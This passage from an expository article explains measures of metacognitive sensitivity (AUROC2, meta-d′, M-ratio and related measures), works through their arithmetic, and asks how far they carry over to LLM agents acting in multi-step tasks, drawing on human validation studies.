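# Validating measures of metacognitive sensitivity for multi-step AI actions

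## What metacognitive sensitivity is, and what it means to validate a measure of it

Metacognitive sensitivity is the degree to which confidence separates correct decisions from incorrect ones. A person with high sensitivity feels sure when right and doubtful when wrong. Psychologists usually measure it by giving people many simple judgements, such as which of two patches is brighter, and asking after each one how sure they are. Researchers now apply the same measures to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Some apply them to agents, which are language models that carry out a task through a series of actions (searching, filling in forms, paying) and see the result of each action before choosing the next.

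The measures were built for one judgement with one known answer, but an agent's work rarely looks like that. Suppose a traveller in San Francisco asks an agent to book a trip to a meeting in Tokyo. The agent takes ten steps and states how confident it is at each one.

| Step | Action | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the request and the meeting dates | 95% |
| 2 | Checks the traveller's calendar | 90% |
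| 3 | Searches for flights | 90% |
| 4 | Chooses a flight that leaves on the 12th and lands on the 13th | 70% |
| 5 | Pays for the flight | 90% |
| 6 | Searches for hotels | 85% |
| 7 | Reserves a room from the 12th | 90% |
| 8 | Buys a train ticket from the airport | 80% |
| 9 | Enters everything in the calendar | 95% |
| 10 | Checks the itinerary and reports the trip as booked | 65% |

Two days later the traveller reads the itinerary and finds that the booking is wrong. The flight lands the day after the hotel reservation starts, and the hotel gives away the rooms of guests who don't arrive on the first night.

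Which of the ten numbers should have been low depends on what the agent was estimating. If it was stating the chance that its current action was correct, the 90% at step 7, where it entered the wrong date, should have been low, and the first six numbers should not. If it was stating the chance that the whole trip would work out, every number from step 7 onwards should have been low. The earlier numbers are then harder to judge, because nothing had gone wrong yet. Perhaps nine in ten trips that look like this one at step 2 end well, in which case 90% was a fair estimate at that step even though this trip failed.

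### Sensitivity, calibration and bias

The vocabulary for a single decision is more or less settled. The decision itself, such as that a flight lands on the 13th, is a type 1 judgement. A type 2 judgement is an estimate of how likely the type 1 judgement is to be correct. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) separate two properties of type 2 judgements that people often confuse. Metacognitive bias is the tendency to report high or low confidence on average. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence distinguishes correct decisions from incorrect ones, whatever its average level.

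A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct, so that about 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence are correct. Some writers use "calibration" and "bias" as synonyms, but a system whose average confidence matches its overall accuracy can still be poorly calibrated if it overstates its chances on some answers and understates them on others.

Two systems that answer the same five questions, each with three right and two wrong, show how far calibration and sensitivity can come apart. One of them always states its base rate, the share of questions it gets right overall:

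| Answer | Stated confidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | correct |
| 2 | 60% | incorrect |
| 3 | 60% | correct |
| 4 | 60% | correct |
| 5 | 60% | incorrect |

The other follows an example of Fleming and Lau's, a quiz-taker who gives 90% to each correct answer and 80% to each error:

| Answer | Stated confidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | correct |
| 2 | 80% | incorrect |
| 3 | 90% | correct |
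| 4 | 90% | correct |
| 5 | 80% | incorrect |

(Five answers are far too few to establish calibration, so these examples assume that each pattern repeats over thousands.) The base-rate system is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check, a possibility that Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. The quiz-taker is badly overconfident, since none of the answers she rated at 80% were correct, yet her confidence perfectly separates her right answers from her wrong ones. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give a more extreme example of a participant who assigns 100% confidence to every correct response and 99% to every incorrect one.

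A score that mixes the two properties can mislead. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and an error as 0, so lower is better. The base-rate system scores 0.24 and the quiz-taker 0.262, so the system that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones does slightly better. Fleming and Lau give the standard decomposition that explains why. The score equals the variance of the outcomes, plus a miscalibration term, minus a resolution term, which measures how far the success rate varies between confidence levels. The outcome variance is 0.24 for both systems. For the base-rate system, the other two terms are zero. For the quiz-taker, resolution subtracts 0.24 and miscalibration adds 0.262.

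Her fault is much easier to repair, because anyone who knew her habits could read "90%" as "right" and "80%" as "wrong". The base-rate system's answers can't be reinterpreted this way because they don't contain that information. Which property matters more depends on the use. A travel office with time to check ten of its hundred bookings needs sensitivity, so that the bad bookings have the lowest numbers. A traveller deciding whether to pay for a refundable fare on a single booking needs a number that matches the actual chance that the booking is right.

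### AUROC, by counting pairs

The most common measure of sensitivity is AUROC. The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but the same number comes out of plain counting. Take every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. Score 1 if the correct answer has the higher confidence, ½ if the two tie and 0 otherwise, then take the average. In symbols, as *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) writes it for a closely related use,

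AUROC = P(p⁺ > p⁻) + ½ P(p⁺ = p⁻),

where p⁺ here is the confidence of a randomly drawn correct answer and p⁻ that of a randomly drawn incorrect one. When the cases are single decisions, psychologists call the result AUROC2, for type 2.

Suppose a system gives eight answers. Its confidence is 95, 90, 80, 70 and 60% in the five correct answers, and 85, 70 and 40% in the three errors. Pairing each correct answer with each error gives fifteen pairs.

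| Correct answer | Against the 85% error | Against the 70% error | Against the 40% error | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 80% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 70% | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1½ |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The points add up to 10½ out of 15, which gives an AUROC of 0.70. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means that confidence does no better than chance. The quiz-taker above scores 1, and the base-rate system scores 0.5 because all its pairs tie.

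AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving all eight confidences changes the system from overconfident to badly underconfident but leaves its AUROC at 0.70. AUROC is similarly independent of calibration in real systems. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) report an AUROC of 0.778 for GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on multiple-choice questions on which it was overconfident throughout.

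In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models review software fixes for 100 tasks, each written by an agent built on the same model, and estimate the chance that each fix worked. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 73%, but only 35% of the fixes worked. The researchers then rescaled the estimates along a smooth curve fitted to the observed successes. This reduced the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success across confidence levels, from 0.42 to 0.01. The rescaling did not change the order of the estimates, so they were still of little use for telling broken fixes from working ones. The AUROC was 0.58, with a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.70, which includes chance performance.

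So we can't infer agents' sensitivity from their overconfidence alone. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that, halfway through long tasks, agents stated a mean confidence of 77%, but only 31% of the attempts went on to succeed. Those figures are compatible with an AUROC of 0.5 or of 1.

Counting pairs also fails when every answer is correct or every answer is wrong, because there are then no pairs and AUROC is undefined. This happens often when people answer few questions. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with a six-question test, had to exclude 64 of the 146 people in one group from its analysis for this reason.

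### Confidence and verdicts in a chain of actions

A trajectory is the full sequence of actions and observations in one complete attempt at a task. Lin and colleagues write it as (s₀, a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T), where s₀ is the starting state and each action a_t is followed by an observation o_t. They write h_t for the history up to step t. The ten steps of the Tokyo booking, together with everything the websites returned, make one trajectory.

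The trip example is ambiguous because it involves two kinds of confidence and two kinds of label. Step confidence is the agent's stated probability that its current action is correct. Outcome confidence is its stated probability, at some step, that the whole task will succeed. A step label records whether one action was correct, and an outcome label records whether the finished task succeeded. Step confidence naturally goes with step labels and outcome confidence with outcome labels, but the AUROC formula does not require this pairing and can be applied to any list of numbers and any list of labels.

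The choice of labels changes the result. Scoring the ten confidences from the Tokyo trip against step labels, with step 7 as the only error, gives an AUROC of 0.39, which is worse than chance. If a stricter judge also marks step 10 as an error because the final check missed the wrong date, the same confidences give 0.72. Under the outcome label, all ten steps are labeled "failed", so there are no pairs of failed and successful steps to compare, and the AUROC can't be computed without including other trips.

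Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, labels every step with the final outcome of its attempt. The confidence c_t at step t should then approximate P(Y = 1 | h_t), the probability of final success (Y = 1) given the history so far. Hathidara chooses this label because long tasks allow many valid routes, so "correct" is often ill-defined for a single action. The drawback is that steps can be labeled as failures even when they did not cause the failure, as happens to six steps in the Tokyo case.

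Finding the step that caused a failure is also hard. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success, which for the Tokyo trip is step 7. The best automated method it tested found the decisive error in under 9% of failures in one set of hand-built agent systems. Human annotation is costly and often ambiguous, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). The two kinds of label can also disagree when a trajectory succeeds despite a bad step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a study of models that grade mathematical solutions, had to deal with solutions that reached the right final answer through incorrect reasoning.

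Outcome confidence also differs from a type 2 judgement in that it is mostly about the future, whereas a type 2 judgement is about a decision already made. When the agent states 90% at step 2, the outcome still depends largely on eight actions it hasn't chosen yet and on how an airline and a hotel behave. Its confidence therefore combines self-assessment with a forecast about the world, and an agent could be good at one and poor at the other.

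### Validity, reliability and nuisance variables

A measure is valid if it reflects what it claims to measure, and reliable if measuring again gives the same result. Measures are less reliable when there are few data. In the set of eight answers above, lowering the confidence of a single error from 85% to 65% raises the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.83. More data would make the AUROC more stable but would not make it valid, because a measure can give the same result every time and still reflect the wrong thing.

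A measure that tracks the wrong thing is usually tracking a nuisance variable, which affects the measure's value but isn't the ability being measured. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) lists three nuisance variables for human experiments: task performance, a preference for one response over the other, and metacognitive bias. In theory, metacognitive bias doesn't affect AUROC, but AUROC tends to rise when the task gets easier. Psychologists developed meta-d′ and the M-ratio largely to correct for that.

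Task difficulty is a particular problem when measuring metacognitive sensitivity in agents. An agent might book ten simple trips, of which nine succeed, and ten complicated trips, of which three succeed. If it states 90% confidence for every simple trip and 30% for every complicated one, without ever checking its work, it is perfectly calibrated. Counting pairs across all twenty trips gives an AUROC of 0.81, which most people would take as a sign of good self-knowledge. Within each group, however, every pair ties and the AUROC is 0.5, so the agent's confidence can't help it tell which trip contains a mistake such as a wrong hotel date.

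Whether that makes 0.81 misleading depends on the claim it is used to support. Knowing which requests are hard helps an office decide which ones to hand to a human, but the number is no evidence that the agent monitors its own actions. Hathidara adds a problem that single decisions don't have, which is that confidence may line up with success merely because a step comes near the end of an attempt. Fleming and Lau could set such problems aside by assuming that difficulty stays roughly constant from trial to trial. Experimenters can arrange that for patches of light, but not for an agent whose third and ninth actions are different tasks.

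Validation therefore has to be empirical, and even measures for people were validated late. Rahnev found that researchers had "mostly assumed rather than empirically established" the properties of their measures. He tested seventeen of them on six large datasets, all from two-choice tasks, because most of the measures apply only to those. Work on language models covers a wider range of questions, but Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) observe in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* that most research on the models' uncertainty still centres on answering one question at a time.

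In *The future of metacognition research*, Katyal and Fleming (2024) warn psychologists against taking a measure that works for confidence in single judgements and applying it to other parts of metacognition that it does not track. They were writing about human self-knowledge, such as people's beliefs about their abilities over long periods, but the warning also applies to an agent that states its confidence at step 2 and is not judged until two days after step 10. We don't yet know how much of the evidence that a measure works on single decisions carries over to chains of actions.

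## How the measures for single decisions work

Most of the measures come from signal detection theory, which models how an observer chooses between two possibilities when the evidence is noisy. In the experiment with two patches of light, an observer says whether the left or right patch is brighter and rates her confidence from 1 to 4. She repeats this for hundreds of rounds, called trials.

### Evidence, criteria and d′

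*Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2014) gives the standard version of the model. Each pair of patches produces a single number x in the observer's mind. A positive x is evidence for "right" and a negative x is evidence for "left". Vision is noisy, so the same pair produces a slightly different x each time. x follows one of two bell curves, centred on +d′/2 when the right patch is brighter and on −d′/2 when the left patch is brighter. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so d′ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. The observer answers "right" if x is above a decision criterion c, and "left" otherwise.

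Nobody can observe x, but researchers can work out d′ and c from the answers. The hit rate (HR) is the share of trials with a brighter right patch on which she answers "right". The false alarm rate (FAR) is the share of trials with a brighter left patch on which she also answers "right". Then

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. The reverse operation is Φ, so Φ(v) is the share of the curve below v.

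An observer with a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16% has a d′ of about 2 and a criterion (c) of 0. A second observer is biased towards answering "right" and has rates of 93% and 31%. Her d′ is also about 2, but her criterion is −0.5, and she answers fewer trials correctly (81% instead of 84%, if both kinds of trial are equally common). An unbiased observer (c = 0) answers correctly with probability Φ(d′/2), which is 69% at d′ = 1 and 84% at d′ = 2.

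The model assigns confidence ratings using additional criteria on either side of c. Evidence is stronger the farther it is from c. For an unbiased observer who sees both kinds of trial equally often, the chance that an answer is correct is 1/(1 + e^(−d′|x|)). At d′ = 2, this rises from 50% when x is 0 to 88% when x is 1 or −1. A four-level scale needs three confidence criteria on each side. If an unbiased observer with d′ = 2 places them at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 from zero, the model predicts the following ratings over 1,000 trials.

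| Confidence | Distance of x from zero | Correct answers | Errors | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | above 1.5 | 309 | 6 | 98% |
| 3 | 1 to 1.5 | 191 | 17 | 92% |
| 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 191 | 44 | 81% |
| 1 | below 0.5 | 150 | 92 | 62% |

*Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) shows that where she should place these criteria depends on her goal. Suppose she has only two ratings, "high" and "low", and wants to rate as many right answers "high" and wrong answers "low" as possible. She should rate every answer "high", because every answer is more likely to be right than wrong. If she wants "high" to mean at least an 84% chance of being correct, she should place the criterion at about 0.83. Neither choice changes how much she knows about her own accuracy, so a good measure of sensitivity should give the same value for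 both.

### The type 2 ROC curve

Researchers can treat confidence ratings as answers to a second yes-or-no question, "Was I right?" They choose a cutoff and count every rating at or above it as "high". The type 2 hit rate (HR2) is the share of correct answers with high confidence, and the type 2 false alarm rate (FAR2) is the share of errors with high confidence. The 1,000 trials above have three possible cutoffs.

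| Ratings that count as high | HR2 | FAR2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.82 | 0.42 |

The same values follow directly from the model. For an unbiased observer with confidence criteria at k and −k,

HR2 = Φ(d′/2 − k) / Φ(d′/2)

FAR2 = Φ(−d′/2 − k) / Φ(−d′/2).

The type 2 ROC curve plots HR2 against FAR2 for every cutoff, with the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) added. AUROC2 is the area under the straight lines joining these points, and counting pairs of correct and incorrect answers gives the same number. Here it is 0.78. An infinitely fine confidence scale would raise it to 0.80 by removing the many ties that a four-level scale creates.

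Instead of using the curve, several researchers have computed a "type 2 d′", z(HR2) − z(FAR2), by analogy with the formula for d′. But the result depends on how freely the observer reports high confidence. The three cutoffs in the table give about 1.4, 1.3 and 1.1 for the same observer. Fleming and Lau trace the problem to a result that Galvin and colleagues published in 2003. The formula assumes that the evidence on correct trials and on error trials follows two bell curves of equal width. But the decision criterion cuts each original curve in two. Correct answers come from the large pieces and errors from the thin tails, so neither set has the shape of a bell curve.

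### Two observers with perfect metacognition

AUROC2 doesn't make that assumption, but it has a different problem. Consider an ideal observer, whose confidence depends only on the distance of x from the criterion and so uses all the evidence behind the decision. Her metacognition is as good as the model allows. Her AUROC2 is the chance that a random correct answer lies further from the criterion than a random error. If φ is the height of the standard bell curve and t is the distance, then for an unbiased observer

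AUROC2 = ∫₀^∞ [φ(t + d′/2) / Φ(−d′/2)] × [Φ(d′/2 − t) / Φ(d′/2)] dt.

The first bracket is the density of errors at distance t, and the second is the share of correct answers that lie further out. The integral simplifies to

AUROC2 = 1 − [Φ(−d′/√2) − Φ(−d′/2)²] / [2 Φ(d′/2) Φ(−d′/2)].

At d′ = 1, this is 1 − (0.2398 − 0.0952)/0.4267, or 0.661. At d′ = 2, it is 1 − (0.0786 − 0.0252)/0.2670, or 0.800.

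| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC2 of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

All four observers make full use of their evidence, so the differences in AUROC2 come entirely from how well they do the task. When d′ is small, strong evidence often favors the wrong answer, and the observer cannot tell when this happens. At d′ = 0 every answer is a guess, and the observer has no way to distinguish the correct guesses from the wrong ones.

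These values are also upper limits. *Confidence measurement in the light of signal detection theory* explains that, if the model holds, a person's AUROC2 can't exceed the value the model predicts from their decisions. An AUROC2 of 0.66 is therefore the best possible score at d′ = 1 but a poor one at d′ = 2, so we can't judge the score without knowing d′.

### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

In *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, Maniscalco and Lau (2012) proposed getting around this problem by running the ideal-observer calculation backwards from the confidence ratings a person gave. Their measure, meta-d′, is the d′ at which an ideal observer with the same response bias would have given those ratings.

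Suppose someone with a d′ of 2 gives high confidence to 59% of her correct answers and 35% of her errors. An ideal observer with the same d′ who gave high confidence to the same share of correct answers would give it to only 14% of errors. The ideal type 2 ROC curves for different values of d′ don't overlap, so only one passes through her point (35%, 59%). That is the curve for d′ = 1, so her meta-d′ is 1. She is right about the patches 84% of the time, but her confidence is only as informative as that of an ideal observer who is right 69% of the time.

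With more than two confidence levels, a person's points rarely all lie on one ideal curve, so software looks for the best fit. Lee, Ruby and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types*, write the quantity to maximise as

L(θ) ∝ ∏ Prob_θ(y | s, r)^n(y, s, r).

Here y is the confidence rating, s is the stimulus (which patch was brighter), r is the response and n is the number of trials with each combination of the three. A four-level confidence scale gives 16 combinations. The symbol θ stands for meta-d′ and the other quantities to be fitted, such as the confidence criteria. The best values make the observed ratings most probable, given the stimuli and responses.

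The fit uses separate type 2 ROC curves for "left" and "right" answers, which matters when a person reports high confidence more readily for one answer than the other. In Maniscalco and Lau's example, an observer with d′ = 2 moves her confidence criteria from −1 and 1 to −1.5 and 0.76. Her overall FAR2 stays at 0.14 while her HR2 drops from 0.59 to 0.54, so her metacognition is worse by the overall curve but unchanged by the two separate curves, and meta-d′ remains 2. Maniscalco and Lau consider it an open question whether this uneven use of confidence should count as a loss of sensitivity.

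Since meta-d′ and d′ have the same units, they can be compared directly:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

M-diff = meta-d′ − d′.

An M-ratio of 1 means that the observer used all the evidence behind her decisions when she rated her confidence. The person in the example has an M-ratio of 0.5 and an M-diff of −1.

The M-ratio and AUROC2 can rank people in opposite orders. Suppose Ana has a d′ of 2 and an AUROC2 of 0.73, and Ben has a d′ of 1 and an AUROC2 of 0.66. Ana's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than Ben's does. But an ideal observer would need a d′ of only about 1.5 to reach 0.73, so Ana's M-ratio is about 0.75, whereas Ben's is 1. AUROC2 is the relevant measure for deciding which of Ana's answers to check, because it describes how useful her confidence is in practice. The M-ratio helps assess whether her confidence could have separated them better, given the evidence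 she had.

Each comparison has a weakness. Dividing by a small d′ magnifies errors, so at d′ = 0.2, an error of 0.2 in meta-d′ changes the M-ratio by 1. Fleming and Lau mention the difference and the logarithm of the ratio as remedies. But a difference of −0.5 could be a loss of half the observer's d′ if d′ is 1, or a sixth if d′ is 3. The next section covers tests of whether either comparison removes the effect of task performance in human data.

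### Other measures

Several older measures need no model. Two of them, like AUROC, can be calculated from pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Let C be the number of pairs in which the correct answer has higher confidence, D the number in which it has lower confidence, and T the number of ties. In the earlier AUROC example, the five correct answers had confidences of 95, 90, 80, 70 and 60%, and the three incorrect answers had confidences of 85, 70 and 40%, so C is 10, D is 4 and T is 1.

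| Measure | Formula | Value for the eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC2 | (C + ½T) / (C + D + T) | 0.70 |
| Gamma | (C − D) / (C + D) | 0.43 |
| Phi | covariance of confidence and correctness, divided by the product of their standard deviations | 0.41 |
| Difference in mean confidence | mean confidence when correct − mean confidence when wrong | 14 percentage points |

Phi is the Pearson correlation between confidence and correctness, with correct answers coded as 1 and errors as 0. The difference in mean confidence is the easiest measure to understand, but it depends on how much of the scale a person uses. Halving all eight confidences would halve it to 7 points and leave the other three measures unchanged.

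Without ties, gamma is 2 × AUROC2 − 1. The two measures differ on coarse scales because gamma ignores ties. Suppose the observer with d′ = 2 had only "high" and "low" to choose from. Her gamma would be 0.87, 0.79 or 0.73, depending on which of the three cutoffs she used. Fleming and Lau object to gamma and phi because this kind of bias, a general tendency towards high or low confidence, distorts them. They recommend AUROC2 as theoretically free of bias, but with only two ratings it still varies from 0.66 to about 0.73 across the same cutoffs. Meta-d′ is 2 in all three cases.

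Rahnev points out that the correction behind the M-ratio can be applied to any of these measures. For example, signal detection theory predicts a value of gamma from a person's d′ and criteria, and researchers can divide the observed gamma by the predicted value or subtract the predicted value from it. He adds eight such measures to the usual list, a ratio and a difference for each of the four in the table.

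A further group comes from process models, which specify how confidence goes wrong. Meta-d′ doesn't do this. It reports how much information is missing and leaves the cause open. Shekhar and Rahnev's model assumes that confidence criteria shift from trial to trial while the decision itself is unaffected. The distance between a confidence criterion and the decision criterion follows a lognormal distribution,

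|c₂ − c| = exp(μ + σ_meta · ε),

where ε is a random draw from a standard bell curve and μ sets the typical distance. The lognormal form keeps a confidence criterion from ever crossing to the wrong side of c. The measure, meta-noise, is σ_meta, and a larger value means worse metacognition.

Boundy-Singer and colleagues instead blame people's misjudgment of how noisy their own evidence is. In their model, confidence depends on |x − c| / σ̂, where σ̂ is the observer's estimate of her own noise and varies from trial to trial. Their measure, meta-uncertainty, is the spread of that estimate. For example, a person who sometimes treats a glimpse in bad light as a clear view has high meta-uncertainty.

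Information theory offers a measure that needs neither bell curves nor criteria. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, takes it from work by Dayan in 2023 and writes it as

meta-I₂ᵣ = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct).

H(correct) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is correct when its confidence is unknown. I(correct; confidence) is how much knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. The ratio is 0 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if it fully determines whether the answer is correct. In the 1,000 trials above, the uncertainty is 0.63 bits and the four ratings reduce it by 0.11 bits, so the ratio is 0.17.

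That observer's metacognition is perfect by the standard of signal detection theory. An equally perfect observer at d′ = 1, with her confidence criteria in the same places, scores only 0.05. Cacioli describes the ratio as a measure of efficiency, but it makes a different correction from the M-ratio. Dividing by H(correct) adjusts for the uncertainty about whether an observer's answers are correct, but not for how much evidence the observer had for judging them.

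The ratio also needs plenty of data. Applying the formula directly to the eight answers gives 0.74, and any reassignment of the five "correct" and three "wrong" verdicts among them would give either 0.74 or 1. Six of the eight answers have a confidence level that no other answer shares, so those levels seem to predict perfectly whether the answer is correct. Cacioli therefore groups confidences into a few bins, shuffles them against the verdicts many times and subtracts the average value that the shuffled data produce.

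### What the measures assume

The measures differ in how much they assume about the task.

| Assumption | AUROC2, gamma, phi, difference in means | meta-I₂ᵣ | meta-d′, M-ratio, M-diff | meta-noise, meta-uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two response options | no | no | yes | yes |
| A known correct answer for each trial | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Independent trials | only for the margin of error | only for the margin of error | yes | yes |
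| Stable criteria | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Confidence refers to the decision just made | only for the interpretation | only for the interpretation | yes | yes |

The formula for d′ requires two kinds of stimulus and two responses. A person choosing among forty flights can be right or wrong, so AUROC2 still works, but d′ doesn't, because there is no pair of bell curves to measure the distance between. Rahnev's ratio and difference versions of the older measures have the same restriction because they use signal detection theory for their predictions. Cacioli concludes that meta-d′ is not well defined for open-ended questions put to language models, though there is some dispute about this.

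Meta-d′ also depends on the shape of the two curves. The standard version assumes they have equal width. Maniscalco and Lau show by simulation that if one curve is wider, the data can look as if the observer had better metacognition for "left" answers than for "right" ones. A real difference in metacognition can also look like a difference in width, so confidence ratings alone may not be enough to tell which explanation is correct.

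Every measure in this section compares confidence with whether a judgement was correct, so it needs a known correct answer. Katyal and Fleming note that some judgements, such as how one is feeling, have no obvious correct answer. These measures do not apply to such judgements.

**Independent trials.** The formula for fitting meta-d′ multiplies the probabilities of all the ratings together, which is valid only if one trial's rating doesn't affect the next once the stimulus and response are known. AUROC2 can be computed on any set of answers, but the usual formulas for its margin of error also assume independent trials. If 1,000 trials were really 100 trials copied ten times, the AUROC2 would be the same as for the original 100, but those formulas would make its margin of error about three times too narrow.

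**Stable criteria.** Ratings given at different times are comparable only if they mean the same thing. Suppose the earlier quiz-taker, who gave 90% for correct answers and 80% for errors, grows cautious halfway through a quiz and switches to 70% and 60%. Her AUROC2 is 1 within each half. If she makes equally many errors in both halves, it is 0.75 over the whole quiz, because a correct answer at 70% now ranks below an error at 80%. Meta-d′ also falls, and Fleming and Lau warn that it can't distinguish such shifts from a real loss of evidence. Meta-noise is the exception because it measures shifts in criteria, but it assumes that the criteria vary by the same amount throughout.

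**Confidence about the decision just made.** The M-ratio compares the evidence in the confidence with the evidence in the decision, so it assumes that both draw on the same evidence. Sometimes more evidence arrives between the decision and the confidence rating, as when a person presses "left" and immediately realises that she meant "right". Servajean and Servajean note that metacognitive sensitivity can then exceed the supposed optimum, which gives an M-ratio above 1. Rahnev observes that meta-noise and meta-uncertainty can't represent this case because they measure only the loss of information in confidence and can never be negative.

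Researchers can compute AUROC2 from confidence that the observer states before or after a decision. If she states it before, AUROC2 measures how well she predicts whether she will be correct, rather than whether she notices her mistakes.

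## Tests of the measures on human data

In theory, dividing meta-d′ by d′ removes the effect of task performance, but it may not do so for real people, because they may not form their confidence the way signal detection theory assumes. Rahnev tested seventeen measures for dependence on task performance and for several other properties. These were all the measures in the previous section except the one from information theory. He used six datasets from the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments in which people rated their confidence. The six datasets cover 1,072 people and more than half a million judgements, all about simple images.

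| Task | People | Trials each | Confidence scale | What Rahnev tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there more X's or O's? | 70 | 3,000 over six days | 4 points | Corruption, metacognitive bias, reliability |
| Which patch contains stripes? | 22 | 1,000 | 4 points | Corruption, metacognitive bias, reliability |
| Which way do the stripes tilt? (three difficulty levels) | 20 | 2,800 | Continuous | Task performance, metacognitive bias, reliability |
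| Which square has more dots? (70 difficulty levels) | 466 | 210 | 11 points | Task performance |
| Which square has more dots? (difficulty adapts to the person) | 484 | 210 | 6 points | Task performance |
| Which way do the stripes tilt? (odds and rewards vary) | 10 | 4,900 | 2 points | Response bias |

Rahnev excluded people who were right on fewer than 60% or more than 95% of trials, or who gave the same answer or the same confidence rating on more than 85% of trials, because their scores can be unstable. The confidence-rating criterion would also have excluded a language model that states 90% confidence almost every time.

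### The corruption test

Researchers don't know a person's true metacognitive sensitivity, so they can't check a measure against it. Rahnev instead degraded the confidence ratings and tested whether the measures changed. His program goes through the trials in order, lowering confidence by one point if the answer was correct and raising it by one point if the answer was wrong. It skips ratings already at the end of the scale and stops once it has changed 2%, 4% or 6% of the trials. These changes make confidence a weaker predictor of correctness, so a valid measure should fall.

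All seventeen measures fell when some of the confidence ratings were altered by one point. In the experiment with X's and O's, meta-d′ fell from 1.14 to 0.98, 0.84 and 0.72 as the share of trials with altered ratings rose to 2%, 4% and 6%, a total drop of more than a third.

Meta-d′ and AUROC2 have different scales, so Rahnev divided each fall by the measure's normal fluctuation. He split the trials into n bins and calculated

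precision = (1/n) Σ (mᵢ − m̃ᵢ) / SD,

where mᵢ is the measure in bin i before corruption, m̃ᵢ is the measure afterwards, and SD is the standard deviation of the uncorrupted values across bins. With 2% of trials corrupted, the average fall over all seventeen measures was as follows.

| Trials per bin | Average fall, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.70 |
| 400 | 1.04 |

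Each doubling of the trials multiplies the fall by about 1.4, as we'd expect if random noise shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. Even with 400 trials, the fall is only about as large as the ordinary variation between bins. Sixteen of the measures had similar precision. The other, meta-uncertainty, scored 0.37 in the X's and O's experiment, against an average of 0.67 for the rest. These scores are averaged over bin sizes and levels of corruption.

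Rahnev concludes that all seventeen measures are valid, but the test is easy to pass. AUROC2 could not have failed it. AUROC2 depends on how often correct answers have higher confidence than errors, so lowering the confidence of a correct answer or raising the confidence of an error can only lower AUROC2 or leave it unchanged. The difference in mean confidence must also fall. The test is more informative for measures that software has to fit, such as meta-d′ and meta-noise, because the fitting could have gone wrong.

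The test also can't show whether a measure isolates one ability. The agent described earlier, which stated 90% confidence for every simple trip and 30% for every complicated one, scored an AUROC of 0.81 without ever checking its work. If we lower its confidence to 30% on one successful simple trip and raise it to 90% on one failed complicated trip, its AUROC drops to 0.71. AUROC therefore passes the test, even though the agent's original score reflected the difficulty of the trips.

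Rahnev also checked whether people who scored well on one measure scored well on the others, and found an average correlation of only about 0.5. The correlation between meta-noise and meta-uncertainty was 0.15, 0.03 and 0.06 in the three datasets he used. Both measures respond to corrupted confidence, but they rank people in almost unrelated orders. He warns against reading much into these correlations, since a third factor such as task performance can raise or lower them, but it is hard to see how both could be good measures of the same ability.

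### Easier tasks and better scores

Rahnev tested the effect of task performance by comparing the same people's scores on easy and hard images. He expressed the change as Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages in standard deviations. By the usual convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. A positive d means scores were higher on the easy images.

| Measure | Uncorrected | Ratio version | Difference version |
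|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-d′ | 2.47 | −0.18 | −0.58 |
| AUROC2 | 2.29 | −0.39 | −0.49 |
| Gamma | 2.95 | −0.11 | −0.39 |
| Phi | 1.34 | −0.17 | −0.30 |
| Difference in mean confidence | 1.81 | −0.23 | −0.55 |

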